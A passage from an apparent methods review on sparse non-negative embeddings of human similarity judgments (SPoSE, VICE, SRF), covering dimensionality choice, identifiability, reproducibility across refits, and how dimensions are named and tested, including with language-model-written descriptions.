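It is doubtful that this works as intended for THINGS, where the share is 65%, or about 1.1 million pairs, which is 17 times as many as the formula needs. Real similarities are noisy, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but the restriction looks mild. Simulations offer better support. When Mahner and colleagues built matrices from a known number of dimensions, their procedure came closer to that number than two standard methods did: the scree test, which finds the point where the eigenvalues level off, and parallel analysis, which keeps the eigenvalues that exceed those of random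 data. However, the simulated matrices came from the same non-negative model that SRF fits, which gives SRF an advantage.

The counts for other datasets are a reason to interpret the number cautiously. SRF selected 10 dimensions for ratings of 120 animal pictures but only 6 for ratings of 120 pictures from many categories, although the second set is surely more varied. People comparing very different things may rely on a few broad distinctions, so that finer properties have little effect on their ratings.

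### Thirty-five dimensions against sixty-six

SRF's 35 dimensions predict held-out THINGS choices almost as well as SPoSE's 66, at 63.97% against 64.12%. With a noise ceiling of 67.67% and chance at one third, SRF's share of the achievable range is

$$\frac{63.97 - 33.33}{67.67 - 33.33} = 0.89$$

The same calculation gives just under 90% for SPoSE. The ceiling has a margin of about one percentage point, so SRF's true share could be from 87% to 92%. The gap between the methods is much smaller than this range.

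We can't conclude that SPoSE's other 31 dimensions are spurious. In a non-negative embedding, a dimension affects a choice only if at least two of the three objects have the property. Suppose that a property applies to 20 of the 1,854 objects. The probability that a random triplet contains two or more of them is about

$$3 \times \frac{20 \times 19}{1854 \times 1853} \approx 0.00033,$$

or 1 in 3,000. Even a perfect dimension for this property could raise overall accuracy by no more than 0.03 percentage points, and thirty of them together could add at most one point. Yet 4.70 million choices include about 1,560 trials with two such objects, which may be enough to detect the property. This is why accuracy can stop improving long before the number of dimensions stops growing.

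Tests that compare objects within a category are more sensitive to narrow properties. The 66-dimensional embedding did better on these tests than the 49-dimensional one, with correlations 0.04 higher on average. It was also built from more data, so the extra dimensions may not account for all of the improvement. SRF's test used 48 objects from different categories, so it couldn't have detected a loss of detail within categories. Thirty-five dimensions are enough to predict choices among random objects, but a researcher who wants to study differences among foods or tools has more reason to use the larger embeddings.

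### How many choices a given number of dimensions needs

In its general form, the *VICE* formula for the number of choices that *m* objects and *d* dimensions need is

$$n \ge \frac{m\,d\,\log(k+1) + \log(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Here ε is the largest acceptable drop in accuracy from the training triplets to new ones, and δ is the probability of a larger drop. The formula assumes that the researcher rounds each loading to one of *k* + 1 values, which makes the number of possible embeddings finite. The conservative settings are ε = 0.1, δ = 0.001 and five values (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). With these settings, a 50-dimensional embedding of THINGS needs about 7.5 million choices.

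This number is so large because the guarantee has to cover every embedding that fitting could have selected. For a single embedding fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most e<sup>−2ε²n</sup> that its accuracy on *n* random triplets is misleading by more than ε. But fitting selects an embedding after looking at the data, so the proof adds up the probabilities for all 5<sup>92,700</sup> possible embeddings, a number with about 64,800 digits.

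Adding the probabilities this way is very cautious. The sum counts two embeddings that differ in one loading separately, even though they make nearly the same predictions and are misleading on nearly the same samples. Almost all the embeddings in the sum also have large loadings everywhere, and a method that favours sparse solutions would never return them. But the figure is too low in one respect, because loadings for THINGS reached 2.6. Covering that range in steps of 0.5 takes seven values, which raises the requirement to 9.0 million.

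The formula requires about 149,000 more choices for each additional dimension. If it were applied literally, the first 1.46 million choices would support only ten dimensions, far fewer than SPoSE and VICE found in them. The formula is useful as a guarantee when planning a study, but it is a poor guide to how many dimensions to keep.

### Is there a natural number?

All these rules produce a number whether or not the data have a natural stopping point. Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, argue that there isn't one. They looked at the spectrum of the 66-dimensional SPoSE embedding, which shows how much variance lies along each principal component, from the largest to the smallest. The spectrum followed a power law, meaning that variance was proportional to the component's rank raised to a fixed negative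 power, so it fell smoothly with no natural cutoff. If objects differed in 40 ways and the rest were noise, we might expect a sharp drop after the fortieth component.

This undermines rules that keep a fixed share of the variance. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), for example, reduced the published SPoSE embedding to the fewest principal components that explain at least 95% of its variance. On a smooth curve, a threshold of 90% or 99% would be just as reasonable and would give a different number of components.

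Gauthaman and Bonner also analysed brain scans of three people who had each seen 8,640 THINGS photographs. They looked for patterns of response that two people shared and that also appeared in responses to images left out of the analysis. They found reliable signal across roughly 1,000 dimensions, and the number of measurement points in each brain region limited how many they could detect.

The evidence from brains is much stronger than that from choices. An embedding with 66 columns has at most 66 principal components, so its spectrum can't show whether people use more. Gauthaman and Bonner expect the curve to continue if researchers relax the sparsity and non-negativity constraints, but they hadn't yet tested this. SPoSE had also removed the weakest dimensions beforehand. A range of 1 to 66 is also short for identifying a power law, since other smoothly falling curves can look similar over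 it.

The brain result is also consistent with an embedding of a few dozen dimensions. The brain's response to a photograph reflects details of that particular image, and most of those details don't affect which of three objects someone picks as the odd one out.

The growth in SPoSE's dimension count is more relevant, and it favours a limit, though not decisively. Hebart and colleagues assumed a curve that levels off, but a count that grew with the fourth root of the number of choices would also go from 49 at 1.46 million choices to about 66 at 4.70 million. With ten times as many choices, the levelling curve would reach about 67 dimensions and the fourth-root curve about 117. A fit that starts with 90 dimensions could not find 117, so this test would need a larger starting number.

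The evidence best supports a few dozen dimensions that account for nearly all the choices one shared embedding can predict, plus an unknown number of weaker properties. Phrases like "the 66 dimensions of object similarity" overstate what is known. Because the number of dimensions depends on the amount of data, a difference in that number between people and networks means little unless the researcher used the same method and the same number of choices for both.

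### Signs of too few and too many

With too few dimensions, separate properties share a dimension. The objects with the highest loadings on it seem to belong to two groups, such as plants and green things that aren't plants, and no single name fits them all. Adding another dimension also still lowers the error on held-out data.

In theory, accuracy can drop suddenly when an embedding has too few dimensions. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo, 2026) studies comparisons of the form "A is closer to B than to C", for which guessing is right half the time. It proves that some sets of comparisons fit perfectly in *D* dimensions, yet no embedding with fewer than a certain fraction of *D* dimensions does much better than guessing. The proof covers only cases where *D* is at least 240, and it uses comparisons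 with random answers, which have no strong dimensions for a small embedding to capture. For human choices, by contrast, going from 66 dimensions to 35 lowered accuracy by 0.15 percentage points.

Mahner and colleagues argue more generally that SRF tolerates a moderately wrong number. They derive a minimum for the error in the loadings, relative to their overall size, when a researcher uses *r* dimensions and the true number is *r*\*:

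$$\left(1 - (r/r^*)^{1/4}\right)^2$$

For 35 dimensions instead of 66, the minimum error is only 2%, but the actual error could still be large. The stability of the predictions is better evidence, though it concerns the similarities more than the dimensions themselves.

With too many dimensions, one property may split into near-duplicates that rank almost the same objects highest. A split can also be a real refinement, as when desserts separate from other food. If the refinement is real, the finer dimension should improve predictions on held-out triplets that contain two desserts and another food.

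Extra dimensions can also fit noise. Mahner and colleagues warn that such dimensions may still look meaningful, so a plausible name is weak evidence that a dimension is real. With 1,854 objects, the six highest-scoring ones on almost any dimension will have something in common. Refitting the model from another random start is a better check, since a dimension that fits noise is less likely to reappear.

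## Checking that the data determine the dimensions

More than one embedding can predict people's choices well. Dimensions are identifiable if the data allow only one set of them, apart from the order of the columns, which doesn't affect dot products. If the data allow several sets, a name such as "metallic" may describe a dimension that arose by chance in one fit.

### Rotation and the two-object example

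SPoSE, VICE and SRF use the loadings only through dot products, which rotation doesn't change. If *W* is the table of loadings and *Q* is a rotation, then *QQ*<sup>⊤</sup> is the identity matrix and

$$(WQ)(WQ)^{\top} = WQQ^{\top}W^{\top} = WW^{\top}$$

(*Q* can also include mirror reflections, such as swapping two columns.) In the paper on SRF, Mahner and colleagues prove that if there are enough observed pairs, then almost always the only nearby tables that fit the same similarities exactly are rotations of the first. An embedding with 66 dimensions can still rotate in 66 × 65 / 2 = 2,145 independent ways. Collecting more choices makes the similarities more precise but doesn't favour any rotation over the others.

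Non-negativity removes some of this freedom by ruling out any rotation that makes a loading negative. Here are three embeddings of two objects, A and B, on two dimensions.

| | A | B | Similarity | Sum of loadings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 | 6.00 |
| Rotated anticlockwise | (1.34, 1.79) | (0, 2.24) | 4 | 5.37 |
| Rotated clockwise | (2.24, 0) | (1.79, 1.34) | 4 | 5.37 |

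The original loadings can be rotated by up to 27 degrees in either direction before one becomes negative, and every rotation in that range fits equally well. SPoSE's L1 penalty is lowest at the two ends of the range, where the loadings have the smallest sum, but it is the same at both ends. A has both properties and B has only one at one end, while the reverse is true at the other, so the two solutions differ by more than the order of their columns.

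Objects that load on only one dimension determine the embedding's orientation. Suppose the set also contains C at (2, 0) and D at (0, 2). Turning the embedding anticlockwise by 10 degrees moves D to (−0.35, 1.97), and turning it clockwise by 10 degrees moves C to (1.97, −0.35), so non-negativity rules out both turns. Each dimension needs such an object, because with C but not D, the embedding could still turn anticlockwise by up to 27 degrees.

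### Conditions for a unique solution

Mathematicians have studied this problem as non-negative matrix factorization, which splits a table into the product of two non-negative tables. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) defines a factorization as identifiable if its columns are unique apart from their order and scale. Similarity matrices are a special case in which both tables are the same *W*. The scale is then fixed too, because doubling a column in one table would double it in the other and change the product.

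The older of the two main conditions is separability, which *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) traces to Donoho and Stodden. For an embedding, it means that every dimension has at least one object that loads on that dimension alone, as C and D do above. In the proof for similarity matrices, rotating an object that loads only on dimension *k* gives a multiple of row *k* of *Q*, so if every dimension has such an object, all of *Q* must be non-negative. But the rows of *Q* are at right angles, and two non-negative rows can be at right angles only if they have no positive entry in the same column. Each row therefore has exactly one positive entry, and *Q* only reorders the columns.

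Separability is a strong requirement that most datasets don't meet. The first SPoSE embedding of THINGS doesn't meet it, because every object has non-zero loadings on at least three dimensions.

A weaker condition is that the loadings are sufficiently scattered. *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) gives it in two parts, which for an embedding with *r* dimensions are:

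1. Adding up non-negative multiples of the objects' rows can produce every non-negative vector *x* that satisfies

$$\sum_{f=1}^{r} x_f \;\ge\; \sqrt{r-1}\,\sqrt{\sum_{f=1}^{r} x_f^2}$$

2. No rotation keeps all the loadings non-negative, except one that merely reorders the columns.

The vectors in the first part form a cone around the direction in which all the loadings are equal, just wide enough to touch each boundary where one loading is zero. This condition requires the objects to cover only that cone, whereas separability requires them to cover all non-negative directions, including the axes. For similarity matrices, the second part is the same as uniqueness. The first part is useful because the second typically holds when the first does.

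*Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) notes that the two conditions are equivalent when there are only two dimensions. This is why the two-object example needed both C and D. With three dimensions, the weaker condition can hold without the stronger one. The six objects below each have two of three properties, one twice as strongly as the other.

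| Object | One solution | Another solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 2) |
| 2 | (2, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 2) |
| 4 | (0, 2, 1) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 5 | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 2, 0) |
| 6 | (0, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 0) |

Both solutions give the same 15 similarities between different objects, and they have the same number of zeros and the same sum of loadings, so neither the data nor a sparsity penalty can distinguish them. But object 1 shares its main property with object 2 in the first solution and with object 3 in the second. These loadings are a borderline case that satisfies the first part of the condition but not the second. If the stronger loading is 3 instead of 2, the rotation that produced the second solution fails because it gives object 1 a negative loading of −1/3. All other rotations fail too, so the dimensions are unique even though no object has only one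 property.

In the general problem with two different tables, the uniqueness theorem requires both to be sufficiently scattered. *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) considers this unlikely in practice, although a sparse table typically meets the condition. For a similarity matrix, only one table has to meet it. SPoSE embeddings are sparse, so they plausibly do. But the theorem also assumes exact similarities and the correct number of dimensions. With noisy choices, solutions with different dimensions can fit almost equally well, even if the noise-free problem has a single solution.

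To find dimensions that the data don't determine, a researcher can check each pair for objects that load on the first but not the second, and for objects that load on the second but not the first. If either group is empty, non-negativity doesn't fix these two dimensions. Suppose every object that loads on a plant dimension also loads on a green dimension. A fern might have 1 on plant and 2 on green, and a frog 0 on plant and 1.5 on green. A rotation of 10 degrees changes the fern's loadings to 1.33 and 1.80 and the frog's to 0.26 and 1.48. All the similarities stay the same and nothing becomes negative, but the frog now loads slightly on plant. Only a plant that isn't green could rule out this rotation, because its green loading would become negative. Even when two dimensions aren't fixed, the others may still be unique, a situation that *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*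 studies.

SPoSE's penalty would usually still select one of the possible plant dimensions, but the selection would reflect the researcher's preference for small loadings rather than people's choices. VICE's uncertainty estimates don't reveal the problem either, because they describe the spread of each loading separately around one solution, whereas a rotation changes many loadings together.

### What choices cannot reveal

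Some properties don't affect odd-one-out choices. If every object had a loading of 1 on a dimension for being a physical thing, the similarity of every pair would rise by 1. In the softmax, each of the three exponentials would be 2.72 times as large, and so would their total, leaving the probabilities unchanged. SPoSE would then remove the dimension because it adds to the penalty without improving the predictions. People may consider it important that the items are physical objects, but the task can't reveal this unless some items are not.

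A property that only one object has also cannot be detected, because no pair of objects shares it. Two properties that always occur together in the same proportions behave exactly like a single dimension.

SRF treats a universal property differently because it fits the values in the similarity matrix directly. Even two objects with nothing in common stay together in about a third of triplets if the third object is just as unrelated. SRF has to account for this baseline, perhaps with a dimension on which nearly every object loads. Such a dimension could come from the design of the task rather than from a property that people noticed.

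### Refitting and matching

The usual practical check is to fit the model repeatedly to the same data from different random starts. All three methods improve the loadings gradually, and they can stop at a solution that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. Different runs can therefore produce different dimensions, and those that appear in only a few runs are a poor basis for a theory.

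Comparing two runs requires matching their dimensions first, because dimension 1 in one run may correspond to dimension 30 in another. The simplest way is to pair each dimension with the one in the other run that correlates with it best. This can hide problems, such as when one run has separate dimensions for plants and green things and another has merged them, because both will match the merged one. One-to-one matching avoids this by using each dimension only once and choosing the pairs with the highest total agreement. Researchers compute it with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems.

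*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared free matching with one-to-one matching on 162 networks with 50 dimensions each. When each dimension could freely choose its best match, 43% of the candidate dimensions in the average comparison were not the best match for any dimension, while others were the best match for several. Free matching raised scores by only 0.012 on average. The two procedures ranked the dimensions almost identically, but only one-to-one matching tests whether each dimension has its own counterpart.

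If a dimension from one run has no good match in another, the researcher can check whether a non-negative mixture of the other run's dimensions reproduces it. A good fit may mean that the other run split the dimension or merged it with something else. It may also mean only that several partly related dimensions add up to a rough approximation.

*VICE* reports the best-known comparison of reproducibility, with 20 random starts for each method. It counts a dimension as reproducible if its correlation with its best match in the other runs is above 0.8.

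| Dataset | VICE: dimensions | VICE: reproducible | SPoSE: dimensions | SPoSE: reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS | 44 | 87.0% | 52 | 81.3% |
| Adjectives | 21 | 76.8% | 22 | 71.6% |
| Foods | 5 | 87.4% | 16 | 62.9% |

VICE's advantage is statistically significant for THINGS and the foods but not for the adjectives. The percentages also favour the method that keeps fewer dimensions. On THINGS, about 38 of VICE's 44 dimensions are reproducible (87.0%), compared with about 42 of SPoSE's 52 (81.3%). On the foods, VICE has about 4 reproducible dimensions and SPoSE about 10. SPoSE seems to find at least as many reproducible dimensions on these two datasets, but also more that don't reappear. VICE is the safer choice for interpreting every dimension in the output, but its stricter pruning probably discards some stable ones.

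The matching in these figures was not one-to-one, and the threshold is fairly lenient. Two dimensions that correlate at 0.8 share only 64% of their variance, so their highest-scoring objects may differ noticeably.

### Matching on one half, scoring on the other

Picking the best match and reporting its correlation on the same objects overstates the match, because the highest of many correlations is high partly by chance. With 1,854 objects, correlations between unrelated dimensions are typically around 0.02, and the largest of 68 would be about 0.05, which hardly matters. With 36 objects and 16 candidates, the largest would be about 0.3.

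A split-half test removes this bias. In the 2025 comparison of people with VGG-16, Mahner and colleagues numbered the objects and divided them into odd and even. They then took these steps:

1. Fit VICE from 32 random starts.
2. For each dimension in a run, find the dimension in another run that correlates with it best on the odd-numbered objects.
3. Correlate the two dimensions on the even-numbered objects, which played no part in the matching.
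4. Average these correlations over runs and dimensions, after a transformation (Fisher's *z*) that makes correlations suitable for averaging.
5. Keep the run whose dimensions are the most reproducible on average.

For SRF, Mahner and colleagues used 30 random starts, one-to-one matching and 100 random splits of the objects. They likewise kept the run most similar to all the others rather than averaging the runs. Averaging two embeddings that both fit perfectly can produce one that doesn't fit. In the two-object example, averaging the two rotated solutions gives A (1.79, 0.89) and B (0.89, 1.79), whose similarity is 3.2 instead of 4.

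The table gives their results for six datasets. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the similarities that the embedding reproduces.

| Similarities from | Items | Dimensions | Explained variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of animal pictures | 120 | 10 | 0.90 | above 0.99 |
| THINGS odd-one-out choices | 1,854 | 35 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| CLIP, a network trained on images and captions | 1,854 | 40 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
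| Word associations | 8,647 | 268 | not applicable | 0.94 |
| Recordings from macaque visual cortex | 1,854 | 78 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Brain scans of one person viewing scenes | 9,841 | 78 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

These reliabilities include the Spearman–Brown correction, which estimates how reliable a test would be if it were twice as long. The correction seems out of place here, because a correlation over half the objects is noisier than one over all of them but isn't systematically lower. Undoing the correction reduces 0.96 to about 0.92 and 0.82 to about 0.69. The uncorrected values are better for comparison with other studies and still show good agreement for THINGS.

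Reliability and explained variance measure different things. The THINGS embedding has the lowest explained variance in the table, partly because each pair appears in so few trials. But its dimensions are much more stable than those of the brain-scan embedding, which reproduces the similarities almost perfectly.

Mahner and colleagues explain how this can happen in their work on the 162 networks. They computed similarity from the distance between two images' activations, with a width setting that controls how quickly similarity falls as the distance grows:

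$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{distance}_{ij}^2}{2\,\text{width}^2}\right)$$

A large width makes all the similarities approach 1. A few dimensions can easily reproduce such a uniform matrix, but it contains little information about how to divide the objects, so splitting or merging dimensions hardly changes the fit. As the width grew, explained variance rose but stability across random starts fell, so tuning the width for explained variance alone would make the dimensions less trustworthy. The best compromise was a width of 0.4 to 0.5 times the median distance.

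Averages can also hide weak dimensions. In the same study, agreement between refits of the same network had a median of 0.84 over 8,100 dimensions but ranged from 0.23 to 0.995. The measure was squared cosine similarity, which is above zero for almost any two non-negative columns, even unrelated ones. To correct for this, the team shuffled the images 1,000 times, took the 95th percentile *a* of the resulting scores as a baseline, and rescaled each score *s* to (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). A study that interprets particular dimensions should report how stable each one is.

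### Recovering known dimensions

Refitting real data shows only whether a method gives consistent results. In a simulation, researchers know the true dimensions and can check whether the method finds them. To test SRF this way, Mahner and colleagues generated random loadings, using a setting that varied how many dimensions each object loaded on, from one or a few for most objects at low values to many at high values. They computed the similarities from these loadings, added varying amounts of noise, and fitted SRF with the correct number of dimensions. They then matched the recovered dimensions one-to-one with the true ones and correlated each pair.

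SRF recovered the dimensions accurately when they overlapped little or moderately, but recovery declined as they became more diffuse. This decline agrees with the uniqueness conditions, since objects that load on every dimension lie far from the boundaries and allow the dimensions to rotate. Noise had only a modest effect. At least within the tested range, overlap therefore harms recovery more than noise does, and collecting more choices reduces only the noise.

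A further simulation made the overlap more realistic by drawing 50 objects and 5 dimensions at a time from the published SPoSE embedding, whose dimensions correlate with one another. At the same level of noise, testing the recovered dimensions detected the true ones more often than correlating each true dimension's similarity matrix with the full matrix. The advantage was largest for dimensions that contributed little to overall similarity. SRF can evidently recover useful information about overlapping dimensions like these, although a full embedding has far more than five.

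Researchers can run a similar test on their own study by treating the fitted embedding as the truth, simulating as many choices as they collected, refitting the model and checking which dimensions reappear. If a dimension doesn't reappear in this favourable setting, there is little reason to trust it in the fit to the real data.

### Stability, uniqueness and psychological reality

A dimension is stable if it reappears when the same model is fitted again to the same data. A stable solution may not be unique, because a penalty or the search procedure can lead every run to the same one of several equally good solutions. Runs can also disagree when there is a single best solution, because they may stop at different inferior ones. If unstable runs differ clearly in how well they fit, the search is probably the cause. If they fit equally well, the data may allow more than one answer.

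Runs from different random starts also use the same data, so if a group of participants happened to make unusual choices, every run would fit those choices. Refitting the model to separate halves of the choices, ideally from different participants, is a stronger test. Even a dimension that passes this test may split when there are more data, as SPoSE's combined plant and green dimension did with the larger THINGS dataset.

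The number of dimensions depends on the method's assumptions. SRF and VICE keep very different numbers of dimensions from the same THINGS choices, yet both embeddings are stable, so stability can't show that either is the only correct description. Dimensions that appear in both embeddings are better supported than those that depend on one method's rule for how many to keep.

Even if the data determine the dimensions, people's minds may not organise objects by them. A mathematically unique solution is unique only among non-negative embeddings of a given size. If people judged brightness on a single scale from dark to light, a non-negative embedding would need one dimension for dark things and another for light things, and both could be stable. A dimension can also be stable and sparse without meaning anything to people. When Mahner and colleagues fitted VICE to choices generated from VGG-16,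 they obtained 70 reproducible dimensions, but raters found fewer of these interpretable than of the dimensions derived from human choices.

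## Naming the dimensions and testing the names

SPoSE, VICE and SRF return columns of numbers, and people name them after looking at the objects with high loadings. The models don't use these names to make predictions, so a wrong name doesn't lower accuracy on new triplets, and refitting the model can't reveal the error. Researchers should treat a name as a hypothesis about which objects load on the dimension.

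### Collecting names from people

Hebart and colleagues asked participants to label the 49 dimensions of the first large THINGS study. According to *How the mind sees the world*, people found most of them easy to label and gave consistent answers, such as "food-related" and "red". This consistency is good evidence that the pictures share an obvious feature, but weaker evidence that the feature determines the loadings, because people looking at the same pictures can all make the same mistake.

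In the 2025 comparison of people with VGG-16, Mahner and colleagues had 12 people in their laboratory label the network's dimensions. For each dimension, a participant saw 30 images in five rows of six. The top row showed the images with the highest loadings, and the lower rows showed images from 8%, 16%, 24% and 32% of the way down the ranking. Participants gave up to five labels, and the team displayed the six most frequent ones as a word cloud.

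The property gets weaker in the lower rows. In the first SPoSE embedding, an average dimension applied to roughly 29% of the objects. If VGG-16's embedding is about as sparse, the images in the bottom row have little or none of the property.

The team named the 68 human dimensions by pairing each one with the dimension from the 2020 study that correlated with it best and reusing that dimension's labels, without repeats, rather than collecting new ones. But there were only 49 sets of labels, so at least 19 dimensions would have been left without a name. Even the 66 dimensions of the larger SPoSE fit would leave two unnamed. A reused name can also be too broad, as when a later embedding splits the 2020 dimension that combined plants with green things.

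### Semantic, visual, mixed or unclear

Many studies also classify the dimensions as semantic (reflecting meaning), visual (reflecting appearance) or mixed (reflecting both). Claims that a network has a visual bias depend on this classification, so its reliability matters more than the reliability of any single dimension's name.

In the 2025 study, two experts from the laboratory rated each dimension without knowing whether it came from people or from a network. They judged whether it was mainly visual, mainly semantic, a mixture or unclear, and agreed 81.86% of the time. They also judged whether it reflected one concept, several concepts or nothing interpretable, and agreed 90% of the time. After a third rater settled the disagreements, five of the 68 human dimensions and six of VGG-16's 70 were labelled unclear.

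These percentages include agreement by chance. If both experts used the four answers to the first question equally often, they would agree on 25% of dimensions by chance, and 81.86% is about three quarters of the way from there to perfect agreement. The answers to the second question may be less reliable, despite the higher percentage. If both experts called 85% of the dimensions single concepts and split the rest evenly among the other answers, they would agree on 73% by chance, and 90% would be only 62% of the way from there to perfect agreement.

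In their 2026 study of 162 networks, Mahner and colleagues asked online participants to label dimensions. The networks had 8,100 dimensions in total, so the team grouped those with similar loadings into 1,059 clusters and chose the most typical dimension from each. For each chosen dimension, participants saw the 64 images with the highest loadings, at most one per object, and labelled the dimension semantic, visual, both or neither. Of 570 participants, 432 passed an attention check, which left about six ratings per dimension.

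Limiting the grid to one image per object stops a single object from filling it, but can hide a very narrow dimension. If only photographs of pianos loaded on a dimension, participants would see one piano and 63 other objects, and would probably choose "neither".

The median participant agreed with the majority label on 67% of trials. When the team split the raters of a dimension into random halves, the two halves reached the same majority label 57% of the time. Agreement depended strongly on the label:

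| Majority label | Average rater's agreement with the majority | Agreement between halves (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Visual | about 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Semantic | about 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Both | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The 67% would be inflated if each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Six people who picked among four labels at random would match the most common label 47% of the time. The 57% avoids this problem because the halves share no raters. If all four labels were equally popular, chance agreement between halves would be 25%.

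When the majority chose "both", 44% of the dissenting votes were for "semantic" and 42% for "visual", as we would expect if each dissenter noticed only one aspect of a dimension that had both. When the majority chose "visual", the most common dissenting vote was "neither", at 43%. Some participants apparently miss subtle visual properties such as texture, so a count of uninterpretable dimensions probably includes some visual ones. Averaging over hundreds of dimensions removes random disagreement but not this tendency to miss visual properties.

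The categories of the two studies also differ slightly. In the 2025 study, experts called a dimension "unclear" when they couldn't determine its kind, and they judged whether it was interpretable in a separate question. In the 2026 study, "neither" meant that the images had no clear property in common. Comparing the shares across the two studies therefore requires care.

### Automatic labels

Human raters may bring their own expectations about what counts as semantic, so both studies checked the labels with methods that need no raters. In 2025, Mahner and colleagues used a word embedding, which describes each word by 300 numbers derived from text, and tried to predict each object's loading on a dimension from the numbers for its name. A dimension that can be predicted well this way probably reflects meaning, since the text contains no pictures, while one that is predicted badly is more likely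 to reflect appearance.

A cutoff of 20% to 30% of the variance best separated semantic from visual dimensions. For the human dimensions, it reached a balanced accuracy of up to 90%, which is the average of the percentages of semantic and visual dimensions sorted correctly. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best cutoff and the team had already removed the mixed and unclear dimensions, which are the hardest to sort.

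In the 2026 study, Mahner and colleagues used two sets of predictors. For meaning, they used word embeddings from BERT, a language model, and distances in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy (a dog is a mammal, a mammal is an animal). For appearance, they used 18 image statistics, such as brightness, contrast and colour, and the first layer of an untrained network. They then used the AUC to measure how well each predictor's success identified the human labels. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dimension with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

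The meaning predictors identified the dimensions that people had called semantic or both, with an AUC of 0.79 for BERT and 0.82 for WordNet, but were at chance for those called visual or both. The image statistics and the untrained network predicted the visual labels, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.75, but failed on the semantic ones. The difference between the two kinds of prediction separated purely semantic from purely visual dimensions with an AUC of 0.90. These results strongly support the distinction between semantic and visual dimensions, but they do not support particular names, because a dimension that WordNet predicts well could be about food, tools or animals.

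Language models that accept images can suggest names. In the same study, three of them (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna) described each of the 1,059 image grids in words. Two language models then scored the descriptions for semantic and visual content, and the team converted the scores into the four labels. These labels matched the human majority for 52% of dimensions. The semantic scores correlated at 0.76 with the proportion of people who saw a shared meaning, and the visual scores at 0.54 with the proportion who saw a shared appearance.

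Mahner and colleagues conclude that the descriptions are informative but can't simply replace human judgments. However, two halves of the human raters agreed 57% of the time, only slightly more often than the descriptions matched the human labels, so much of the mismatch may come from inconsistency among the raters. A researcher could reasonably use a language model to draft names for thousands of dimensions and have people check those that a conclusion depends on.

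A plausible description can also be too general to identify a dimension. For one grid, all ten raters saw nothing in common among the images, and two of the three models found no theme either. The third, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote that many of the images emphasised a single colourful, easily recognisable subject with little background clutter. That description fits a large share of the photographs in THINGS, so it explains almost nothing about why these 64 have the highest loadings.

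### How a name can be wrong

The most common mistake is to name a dimension from its top images alone. In the 2026 study, raters saw 64 of 22,248 images, or 0.3%. If all 64 show animals, then the images with the highest loadings are animals, but animals in general may not have high loadings. For example, if a collection contains 200 animals, and 90 of the 100 objects with high loadings on a dimension are animals, the name "animal-related" fits 90% of the high-loading objects, but 110 animals don't have high loadings. The dimension may instead be about fur, or about animals in natural surroundings.

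A dimension is also hard to name when several properties occur together in its top images. One dimension in the 2026 study had close-up photographs of prepared food at the top, many on white plates or in bowls. Eight of nine raters called it semantic, and "food" is the natural name, but the top images can't show whether food, the close-up view or the round white plate produces the high loadings. To find out, a researcher needs images that separate these properties, such as a close-up of a watch, an empty plate, and a market stall of vegetables seen from a distance.

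A single name can also cover a mixture of properties. A word cloud with "plant" and "green" equally large could describe a dimension for green plants, or one on which brown plants and green cars both score high. The four labels in the 2026 study don't distinguish these cases well, because "both" means that the images share a concept and an appearance, and brown plants and green cars share neither. The second question in the 2025 study, whether there is one concept or several, addresses this directly.

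Finally, a name can accurately describe images that a dimension has grouped by chance, as can happen when a surplus dimension fits noise. Researchers can help measure this risk by also showing raters some grids of randomly chosen objects. The share of random grids in which raters find a common property is a baseline for how often they see a theme where none exists. The 2026 study included only the opposite check, a grid of dogs that any attentive participant should have called "semantic" or "both".

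### Testing a name

If researchers choose a name after seeing the top objects, they can't test it on the same objects. A simple remedy is to show the people who supply the names only half of the objects and test the names on the other half.

People who know only a dimension's name should be able to place new objects on the dimension. Hebart and colleagues ran a similar test in 2020. *How the mind sees the world* explains that participants learned each dimension from example images with high and low values, not from its name. They then rated individual objects on the dimensions, and the ratings predicted how similar people would find pairs of those objects. The result shows that people can grasp the dimensions and apply them to single objects. It doesn't test the names, because different names wouldn't have changed the outcome.

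The 2020 test also assessed the dimensions together, so the predicted similarities would hardly have changed if people had misunderstood one minor dimension out of 49. A test of names should give participants the word alone and correlate their ratings with the loadings separately for each dimension. This would be easier for names like "green" and "repetitive", which are dimensions in *Core dimensions of human material perception*, because anyone can rate how repetitive a photograph of a material looks. Raters would find a name such as "miscellaneous household" much harder to apply.

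The same caution applies to predicting existing ratings. Mahner and colleagues could predict ratings of familiarity and pleasantness from the SRF dimensions of word associations, but they used all the dimensions at once for each rating. This shows that the embedding contains information about these ratings, not that any one dimension should be named "pleasantness".

A name should also account for middle and low loadings, so the test objects should come from the whole range, including zero. Raters who know the name can judge which of two objects fits it better, and their judgments should match the order of the loadings in the middle of the range as well as at the top. Objects that clearly have the named property but a loading of zero are particularly useful. If every bird has a loading of zero on an "animal" dimension, a name such as "mammal" may fit better.

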